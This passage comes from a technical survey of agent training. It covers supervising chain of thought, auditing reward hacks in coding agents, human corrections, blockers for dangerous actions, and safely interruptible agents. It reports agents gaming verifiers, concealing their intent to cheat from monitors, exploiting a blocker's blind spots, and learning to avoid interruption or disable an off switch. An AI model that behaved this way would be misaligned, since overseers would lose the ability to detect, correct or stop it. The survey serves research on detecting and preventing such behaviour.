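An exact step reward can therefore improve reasoning well beyond what a correct decision requires. But few tasks have an exact step reward, and the models tested were small and gave single answers. The oracle also measures whether an explanation is right about the access policy, so a model could meet that standard with an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

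### Rewarding the written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to find out what an agent is trying to do. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that this text may not represent the model's internal reasoning. The text can still be informative, as long as training doesn't create an incentive to change it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the effect of supervising an agent's reasoning during training. They worked with a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and often wrote openly that it intended to. A second language model, used as a monitor, caught far more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward.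 Light pressure improved the agent's behaviour. Under strong pressure, the agent still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped revealing its intent, so the monitor became useless for detecting this remaining cheating.

In Farquhar's loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. In that task, the pressure to make profitable decisions was enough to make the agent convey nationality in disguised form, whether or not the monitor penalized plain statements.

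Leaving the reasoning out of the reward is therefore safer, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) penalized only the final output and found that the reasoning could still become less informative. They identify two causes. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look harmless may do the same in its reasoning. Second, harmless-looking reasoning tends to precede harmless-looking outputs, because the output follows from the reasoning, so training reinforces both. The effect was smaller when they changed training to keep the output penalty from acting on the reasoning.

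Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, offer a way to predict before training how a reward will affect a model's written reasoning. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the written reasoning. The two parts conflict if the reasoning needed to earn the first would lose the second, and in that case they predict that the reasoning will become less revealing. They expect no effect if the parts are unrelated and an improvement if the parts support each other. In their experiments, the reasoning did become less revealing when the parts conflicted.

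For the coding agent, a penalty on reasoning that mentions cheating conflicts with a test suite that rewards cheating. Repairing the tests removes the conflict. The developer can then keep the monitor outside the reward and use its alerts to decide when to stop a run. Asking for readable language is less risky, because an agent can usually solve the task in any language. R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's model trained without a reward for consistent language, mixed languages in its reasoning. Training on outcomes can therefore make reasoning harder to read even when the agent isn't cheating.

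### Choosing step supervision for the two agents

Outcome-only training can use step scores to assign credit with little loss in performance, as long as the verifier's result takes priority. For the coding agent, a developer could use these scores on tasks where every attempt fails, and add programmed checks wherever a step has a definite right answer. If the developer instead adds learned step scores to the test reward on every task, the agent can learn to produce steps that look good at the expense of correct work, as the collapse in *Stop Summation* suggests. These methods don't make the agent's long-term plans easier to understand.

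When approval is used for safety, it works only to the extent that it replaces delayed outcomes in training. A developer can make that change for a single step. If the coding agent writes some of the tests that will later score its patch, the developer can reward the test-writing on a reviewer's approval alone and train the patch on the test results. The agent then gains nothing by making the tests easy, and most of its training still uses RLVR. However, it can't learn from the eventual result which tests were most useful.

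The fitness agent would lose much more under MONA. Its heart-rate reward arrives weeks after each recommendation, so a coach would have to approve each recommendation in advance, and the agent would learn nothing from the readings. Silver and Sutton wanted to escape this kind of human prejudgement. The coach could draw on exercise research, but if the coach began to approve whatever advice had raised this agent's readings, the tracker and any faults in it would again shape the reward.

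## Auditing what the environment's reward accepts

Most developers of coding agents will keep rewarding test results, because nobody has time to approve every step. They therefore need another way to measure how good the passing patches are. If the share of patches that pass the tests rises from 50% to 80% during a training run, while the share of passing patches that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%, then the share of all patches that pass and are correct falls from 45% to 40%.

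| Share of all patches | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests and are correct | 45% | 40% |
| Pass the tests but are wrong | 5% | 40% |
| Fail the tests | 50% | 20% |

An agent's average reward can rise by 30 points while the agent does less correct work than before. The developer can discover this only through an audit, an expensive but trustworthy check of whether accepted work is correct. A person or a much stronger test suite from another source can do the audit, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on the check that supplies the reward.

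### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues sort an agent's responses into correct, hacked and rejected. They count every wrong response that the verifier accepts as a hack, including an honest mistake that the tests happen to miss, and they assume that the verifier never rejects correct work. Let $p_G$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of correct and hacked responses, $p=p_G+p_H$ the acceptance rate, and $q=p_H/p$ the hacked share of accepted work. Then $p_G=p(1-q)$, and over time

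$$\dot p_G=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q .$$

Correct work declines whenever the loss from a rising hacked share, $p\,\dot q$, exceeds the gain from rising acceptance.

To find out when $q$ rises, take the gradient of the log-probability of each group, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more common fastest. Call these directions $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$, with $N$ for rejected responses. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward,

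$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

The hacked share grows when the bracket is positive. Hack bias is never negative, because hacks earn reward and so contribute to each update in proportion to their share. Leakage can be positive or negative. If learning to read bug reports closely helps the coding agent write correct patches more than it helps the agent cheat, leakage is negative and counteracts growth in the hacked share.

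In the simplest case, the agent has one task and three possible patches, one of each kind, with a separate adjustable score for each. The right-hand side then reduces to $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, so training widens the lead of whichever accepted patch is already more common. Shared parameters make the outcome harder to predict. In a small simulated problem where the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted responses were hacks at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also determine whether correctness fell, so a developer can't judge the danger from the starting share of hacks alone.

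### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone can learn from the training record, which consists of the prompts, responses, verifier results and everything computed from them.

The proof about detection compares two possible worlds. In one, every patch that passes the tests is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The tests return the same results in both, so the agent gets the same rewards and updates and ends up with the same record. A monitor that uses only the record must give the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

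Knowing that some patches are hacks isn't enough to identify them. If two worlds give opposite labels to every passing patch, a guess that is right in one is wrong in the other, so for any given patch the monitor errs at least half the time in at least one of them.

In the same pair of worlds, an update that makes hacks rarer in one makes correct work rarer in the other. So no adjustment based on the record alone, including KL penalties and gradient penalties, is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct work. Everitt and colleagues used a similar symmetry in their proof about corrupted reward sensors.

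These are worst-case results over every possible labelling, including one where deleting the tests counts as a correct fix. A maintainer who reads the patches can rule out that labelling, and Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge can remove the obstacle. So a monitor with a good idea of what cheating looks like may work well in practice, but rerunning the same tests or keeping more detailed logs doesn't supply that knowledge.

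### Using audits to correct the training

Audit labels can enter training directly. From the hacks that auditors find, the developer estimates $h$, the gradient of the hack probability, and subtracts a multiple of it from each update. Unfortunately, hacked and correct patches have a lot in common, and an update that suppresses one may suppress the other. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of $h$ that lies along the reward gradient $g$:

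$$u=-\lambda\Big(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{g\cdot g}\,g\Big).$$

This correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged at that moment, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

The auditors can check just a sample of the accepted responses. If they check each one with probability $\rho$ and count each hack they find as $1/\rho$ hacks, their estimate of $h$ is right on average, though a small $\rho$ makes it noisy.

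The guarantee requires correct labels, audits that cover all the hacks (or at least point in a direction that reduces them overall), and a correction strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the reward. If these conditions last, then

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the correction's strength and $D$ an upper limit on the reward's pressure toward hacks. With $\lambda\kappa=1$ and $D=0.4$, for example, the bound on the hacked share settles at 10%.

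They tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace six digits according to a substitution table, giving a twelve-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. The results table shows averages over five runs on new prompts.

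| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

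Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection helped mainly at the start. Under full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but the final results were about the same. Without the projection, the correction is close to giving each audited hack a negative reward, which is much easier to add to an existing system.

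The test was favourable to auditing. There was one main hack, the researchers had taught it to the model, and it already made up more than half of accepted answers. If only one accepted patch in a thousand were a hack, auditing 72 accepted patches would have a 93% chance of finding no hacks. The labels were also exact, which a maintainer's labels would not be.

### Weak tests and tricks that work everywhere

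A weak verifier doesn't always cause this kind of growth. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small code models on 250 short Python exercises. One version of each model was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. In the main experiment, on exercises where the original tests had looked weak beforehand, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. But the overall share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow measurably in 400 steps. On new exercises, the version trained on the original tests scored 0.2 percentage points below the other, and the gap was probably no more than 0.75 points. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong answers before training.

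Li and colleagues suggest an explanation, though they haven't tested it on large models. In Zhang's exercises, each weak test suite accepted different mistakes, so a mistake that earned reward on one exercise usually failed on others. In Moya's experiment, by contrast, copying the hint worked on every prompt.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this explanation. They gave models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked only that the rule gave the right labels for the trains described. Some models gave no rule and listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes on any task of this type. GPT-5 sometimes disguised such a list as a rule that named individual cars.

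To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and run the same answer again. A real rule still works, while a list of names fails. They counted the answers that passed before the renaming but not after it, out of 1,000 tasks per model:

| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort | 0, 32, 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 |
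| OLMo 3.1 32B, with longer RLVR training | 13 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The table is weak evidence for this, since two RLVR models took no shortcuts and OpenAI's training methods are presumed. Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks, using the original verifier as the reward for one and the renaming check for the other. With the original verifier, the two measures diverged at around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

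A developer can apply the same idea to the coding agent by changing names, constants or the order of inputs wherever a correct program should still work. This would expose a patch that recognizes the test inputs, with almost no effort and no human auditor. It wouldn't catch a patch that exits early with a success status, because exiting early doesn't depend on the inputs.

### Model judges and planted hacks

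Language models can audit far more transcripts than people can, but they miss a lot. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 coding transcripts, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain hacks of 54 types. A language model wrote the transcripts and three software engineers reviewed them. The engineers' agreement on whether a hack was present was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

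The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared transcripts in groups. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked transcripts and one for honest ones, so it isn't the share of hacks caught. Each F1 score combines how many transcripts of that kind the judge finds with how often it is right when it applies that label. With one transcript at a time, a judge that called everything honest would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 never labeled an honest transcript as hacked but missed most of the hacks, and it improved the most when comparing transcripts. These were leading models in January 2026, and newer ones may do better.

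Comparing attempts is convenient in RLVR because the developer already has several for each task. It worked best when most attempts in the group were honest, so it may fail once the agent cheats on nearly every attempt. The judges were also much better at naming mechanical hacks, such as edited tests, than hacks that depended on context, such as misuse of a tool or leaked information. They often judged a transcript free of hacking because the user had accepted the work or the agent had admitted a shortcut.

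Software records every use of a planted hack, so no one has to judge whether an agent used one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted hacks in it, such as a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's source code, or a file with the opponent's instructions. Twelve models each played 21 games in runs of three, and on average they used a planted hack in 17.2% of runs. Individual models' averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

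In further experiments with some of these models, harder games usually led to more hacking. Forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. In one word game, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again in later games, so an auditor who finds one hack in a long session should check the rest of the session.

The records are exact, but the definition is crude, because opening the solution file counts as a hack. Results on planted hacks are also weak evidence about other kinds of flaws, since a model's hacking rate on one type poorly predicted its rate on another. Planted hacks are better suited to evaluation than to training, because rewarding them teaches the agent to use them, and penalizing them may teach it to avoid only the planted ones.

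### How many audits, and of which work

If a share $r$ of accepted patches are hacks, the chance that $n$ random audits find none is $(1-r)^n$. To rule out a given hack rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough clean audits to bring this below 5%:

| Hack rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A few clean audits prove very little. Zhang points out that finding no errors in four passing programs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 60%. Audits should also cover many different tasks, because errors cluster. Ten patches from one repository with a weak test suite may all contain the same mistake.

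Measuring a decline in correct work takes more audits than finding a hack. In the example at the start of this section, 100 audits at each checkpoint would show clearly that the hacked share had risen from 10% to 50%, but the developer would need about 300 to show reliably that correct work had fallen from 45% to 40%.

Sampling all accepted patches at the same rate wastes effort if the developer already suspects some of them. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 accepted patches. The auditors check half of the flagged patches and find 10 hacks, then check one in twenty of the others and find one. Each hack found among the flagged patches counts as two, and the one found among the others counts as 20, so the estimate is 40 hacks, or 4% of accepted patches. This estimate is noisy because half of it comes from a single patch sampled at a low rate, but an audit of only the flagged patches would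 have missed that half entirely.

A reasonable procedure for the coding agent is:

1. Before training, sample about 16 attempts at each task from the starting model and run both the reward's tests and a stronger, independent suite. In Zhang's main experiment, this predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repair or remove the worst tasks.
2. Test the verifier on unusual answers, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends, to find flaws that the starting model doesn't yet use, such as treating printed text as proof of success.
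3. At each checkpoint, audit a random sample of newly accepted patches, with extra audits where a monitor raises an alarm or the agent has suddenly begun to succeed. Clean results from an earlier checkpoint don't cover tricks the agent has learned since.
4. Multiply the acceptance rate by the correct share of audited patches to estimate correct work, and stop if it falls while the reward rises.
5. Group the hacks by method, and first block those that the agent already uses on many tasks. When Li and colleagues compared repairs, the verifier's reward ended above 97% whichever flaw they fixed, so the reward curve would not have shown which repair was better.

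### Auditors and their labels

For the coding agent, good auditors are maintainers who didn't write the reward's tests and can run the patch on a clean machine. For the fitness agent, the auditors might be a clinic that measures resting heart rate and a coach who asks the user about sleep and injuries. The tracker doesn't accept or reject the agent's work at a single moment, so Moya's theorems don't apply directly, but the developer can still compare a random sample of reported improvements with the clinic's findings.

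Some projects have a model check every attempt during training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes memory and computation for a second model throughout the run. Human auditors are slower, but they only have to check a sample.

Much of what developers learned from human labelling applies here. Auditors need written instructions and enough time, and they shouldn't know which checkpoint produced a patch. Two people should label some of the same patches, since frequent disagreement may mean that the task is unclear. The patches must come from the current agent because labels, like reward models, become outdated as the agent changes. The Bradley-Terry formula is unnecessary because auditors judge whether each patch is correct instead of comparing patches.

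The standard for a correct patch also needs checking. Zhang used written rules, approved by a person, to classify all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main experiment that had failed the extra tests. Only 47.6% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons that included faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. The first version of the rules had put the share of wrong programs at 68.8%. A developer who penalized every program that failed the extra tests would have penalized many acceptable ones.

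### When the auditor can be fooled

Auditors may also accept bad work, as the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments did more often after the model was trained. If an auditor misses 40% of hacks at random, the developer needs 249 clean audits to rule out a 2% hack rate, up from 149. More audits won't reveal a kind of hack that the auditor always misses.

Training on the labels can then make undetected hacks more common. Suppose accepted work is 60% correct, 20% hacks that the auditor recognizes and 20% hacks that the auditor misses. If training eliminates the recognizable hacks and the other two groups keep the same ratio, accepted work becomes 75% correct and 25% undetected hacks, and the audits find no hacks. Moya's proofs then apply again, because the tests and the auditor together form a new verifier, and the record of their verdicts can't reveal the errors they both accept.

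The developer can partly measure how many hacks auditors miss by mixing known hacks into the audit queue. An auditor who finds 24 out of 40 catches about 60% of hacks of that kind. The known hacks should include subtle ones, or the catch rate will look too high. A model shouldn't audit its own work. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognizing their own wrong programs when those programs had passed the tests.

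Very few tasks have an exact check like the one for access-control explanations, so the best available safeguard is usually a second, more thorough audit of a small random sample. For the coding agent, a maintainer might spend an afternoon reviewing each sampled patch, or follow it for a month after release. The developer should keep the labels from this audit out of training.

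## Correcting the agent while it learns

A supervisor who watches the agent work can rate an action, take over the controls or block a dangerous move, whereas an auditor finds a bad patch only after the agent has written it. The supervisor's corrections apply to what the agent is doing at that moment, unlike the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected during training. Most research on such corrections has used robots and games, where reward already depended on results, so it carries over to environmental reward more easily than research on chatbots does. But the supervisor has to keep up with the agent, and if stepping in lowers the agent's reward, the agent can learn to avoid the supervisor.

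### Praise and blame

The simplest way to correct an agent is to press one key for "good" and another for "bad". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which the agent learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's rating of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It ignores environmental reward. It also doesn't add up future ratings, because the method assumes the trainer has already considered an action's later effects. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in fast tasks the agent spreads each rating over its recent actions.

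Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best method in the comparison, which searched for a good policy using the game's own score, learned nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared about 586,000 lines. Knox and Stone suggested relying on human ratings early in training and on environmental reward for fine-tuning.

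TAMER assumes that an action in a given state deserves the same rating throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people don't rate this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants who had previously seen the dog behave badly gave its first step an average of +9.8. Those who had seen it take the mediocre route gave the same step −18.3, and those who had seen it take the best route gave it −10.8.

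The ratings seem to express how much better an action is than what the agent usually does. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total when following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose three exercise plans are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the fitness agent usually recommends the worst plan, the middle one has an advantage of +1. Once the agent usually recommends the best plan, the middle one has an advantage of −1.

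MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, uses each rating $f$ as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy's parameters directly:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\, f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

with $\alpha$ the step size. Praise makes the action more likely, blame makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing, so the trainer can stop praising a behaviour once the agent has learned it. One of the researchers taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft.

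With TAMER, the same robot unlearned good behaviour when the praise became weaker. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a burst of praise has taught the robot to expect a rating of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer gives it +1. That pulls the prediction for staying still down toward 1, and once it drops below 3, the robot starts to move. In COACH, the same +1 makes staying still more likely.

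### Live ratings added to an environmental reward

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) added live human ratings to the environmental reward at every step. Fifty people with no training in the method each guided agents for 10 minutes, hovering a mouse over a scale to give a continuous rating. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the ratings, then replaced the person for another 10 minutes of training.

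In two maze games, one about finding treasure and the other about catching an opponent, agents guided by human ratings had success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained on environmental reward alone, and reached those agents' level in half the time. In a simple bowling game, there was little difference. In the maze games, a reward that experts designed by hand worked better than the human ratings. People who scored higher on tests of spatial reasoning and reaction time tended to train better agents, but the strength of the link is unclear because the paper reports an impossible correlation of 7.522.

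Unlike potential-based shaping, adding ratings to the reward isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, because an agent could collect more praise by prolonging the task. The maze games discouraged this with a penalty of 1 point per step, which cancelled even the highest rating. A developer who copies the method without such a penalty should expect some agents to drag out the task to collect ratings.

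Live ratings are hardly practical for the coding agent during large-scale training, when thousands of copies work at once. A predictor of the ratings could score every copy's work, but it is a reward model, and like any reward model it can become less accurate as the agent changes.

### Taking over the controls

When a supervisor knows what the agent should do, a demonstration is more informative than a rating. But an agent that only imitates a fixed set of demonstrations soon reaches situations they don't cover. If it makes an uncorrected mistake on 1% of steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, and after that it may have no relevant demonstration to imitate.

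DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, deals with this by letting the agent act and asking an expert what to do in the situations the agent reaches. The developer adds the answers to the dataset, retrains the agent and repeats. Later versions change who decides when the expert steps in. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the supervisor decides in HG-DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger requests help when a situation looks new or risky.

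All these methods imitate the expert, so *OHP-RL* (2026) points out that the quality and coverage of the corrections limit the result. Newer systems put the corrections into reinforcement learning instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe one called HIL-SERL, which works as follows:

1. A person operates the robot for about five minutes to collect examples of success and failure. A classifier trained on these camera images then supplies the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
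2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises, and the person takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or heads for trouble.
4. The system stores the person's actions with both the demonstrations and the practice data, and the robot's own actions with the practice data only. Each update draws equally from the two stores.

Robots trained this way succeeded in every test of every task, such as inserting a memory card or assembling a shelf. Robots that imitated the same amount of human data succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 1.8 times as long to complete a task. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took six hours. One task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, was too fast for live corrections, so the robot learned it from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

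*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used corrections to train a much larger model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. People label each attempt as a success or failure. The robot loses 1 point per step and a large number for failing. A second model learns to predict the total points still to come in an attempt, and the developers use its predictions to mark each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold. They train the robot's model on all the actions with these marks, then give it the "better" mark as an instruction when the robot is in use. They mark every human correction as "better", whatever the second model predicts.

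On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues say that corrections alone wouldn't have been enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work and operators can fix large mistakes but not subtle matters such as overall speed. The researchers also restarted from the pretrained model in each round to prevent drift, which also worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

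### How good the corrections are

Experiments from 2026 suggest that not every correction is an improvement. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people, all of whom knew how to operate robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, by the researchers' reference measure. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that human control of humanoid robots will be of mixed quality, and cites work in which a mismatch at the handover of control made a robot's hand jump and worsened its later behaviour.

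If these figures are typical, the agent may learn more from when a takeover happens than from what the supervisor does next. RLIF, a 2023 method, gives the agent a negative reward whenever a takeover begins. The supervisor then only has to recognize trouble, and the agent can learn to do better than the supervisor's corrections. But this method directly rewards the agent for avoiding takeovers, whether by working well or by hiding its mistakes.

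HIL-SERL's perfect scores have also not carried over to every set of tasks. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested it on five other real tasks and measured an average success rate of 58%, with 10% on assembly. A modified method that looks for poor actions just before each takeover reached 82.5%, and cut the intervention rate from 47% to 32% and the average training time from 81 minutes to 63.

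Automating the takeovers also saves human time. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned system raised average success by 8.6% over HIL-SERL and needed 57% fewer human interventions. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, lets the system choose when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, but a person can still override it.

### Blocking dangerous actions

If a mistake is irreversible, taking over from the agent even a second late may be useless. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person check every action before it took effect. If the person judged an action catastrophic, the system substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, they trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it checked the agent's actions from then on.

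Researchers tested the Blocker on three Atari games and chose a catastrophe for the agent to avoid in each. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. No catastrophes occurred in either game. In Road Runner, the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, and the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

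An earlier Blocker had failed in Road Runner. The agent could repeat the easy first level and score more points by dying at the right moment. The Blocker stopped the usual method, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognize danger there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent had found the Blocker's errors by seeking reward, much as a policy finds the errors of a reward model.

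Penalties without blocking never reduced catastrophes to zero. In Pong, the trained agent's probability of trying a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since an agent that stops making a mistake sees few examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. A developer whose agent keeps learning should therefore keep the Blocker running.

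The main obstacle is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N,$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one action, $\rho$ the number of actions per catastrophic one, and $N$ the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ would have been about 100,000 and the person would have needed 110 days.

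Suppose one in 1,000 of the fitness agent's recommendations is dangerous and a coach takes 30 seconds to judge each recommendation. Collecting 120 dangerous examples would take 1,000 hours, and dangerous health advice is probably harder to recognize than a paddle near the edge of a screen. Writing dangerous examples deliberately would take less time, but they may not include the mistakes the agent actually makes. The coding agent's developer can prevent many dangerous actions with ordinary permissions, such as denying network access, and use the learned Blocker only for commands whose danger depends on context.

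### When interruptions lower expected reward

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot loses reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside even on dry days. In a more dangerous case, an agent might learn to disable its off switch.

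Their remedy treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. Let $I(s)$ be the probability that the agent's designers want a stop in state $s$, $\theta$ the probability that the stop takes effect, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ what the agent then does. The agent acts according to

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)=\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi .$$

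The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, $\theta$ can rise toward 1 during training while $\pi$ still approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action and moves it toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

The maximum is the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next, so an interruption doesn't lower it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent took, $r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$. If a supervisor forced that action, its low value reduces the estimated value of the action before it. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in this formula with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

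Here is an example with numbers adapted from their proof. Sorting gives a reward of 0.9 per step and keeps the robot inside. Going out to load a box gives 1, and bringing it in gives another 1. On half the robot's trips, a supervisor stops it while it is outside, so it gets 0 for that step and ends up back inside. Let $\gamma=0.5$.

Q-learning values both places as if the robot will earn 1 at every step, so each is worth $1/(1-0.5)=2$. Going out is worth $1+0.5\times2=2$, and sorting is worth $0.9+0.5\times2=1.9$. With Sarsa, being outside is worth the average of bringing the box in (1.9) and stopping (0.9), or 1.4. Going out is then worth $1+0.5\times1.4=1.7$, and sorting is worth 1.8.

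| Algorithm and record | Sort inside | Go outside | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1.9 | 2.0 | Fetch boxes |
| Sarsa with the correction | 1.9 | 2.0 | Fetch boxes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | 1.8 | 1.7 | Stay inside |
| Q-learning, with the stop recorded as a failed attempt to bring the box in | 1.8 | 1.7 | Stay inside |

The last row shows that the developer has to record a stop as a different action, as well as choose the right algorithm. If the training data show the robot trying to bring the box in and earning nothing, Q-learning treats the interruption as a risk of going outside.

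HIL-SERL meets both conditions in form, because it records the person's action during a takeover and estimates the value of the next step from the robot's own policy. Nobody has proved that it is safely interruptible. Its developers warn about the opposite error, in which long takeovers that end in success make the value estimates too high, especially early in training. A robot might then learn to seek situations where a person finishes the job.

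### Where the guarantee weakens

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require a fixed environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach every state from every other and tries every action infinitely often. An agent that can break something permanently doesn't meet these conditions. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. If the world keeps changing and the agent keeps learning, its estimates may never settle, and recent interruptions can go on affecting its behaviour.

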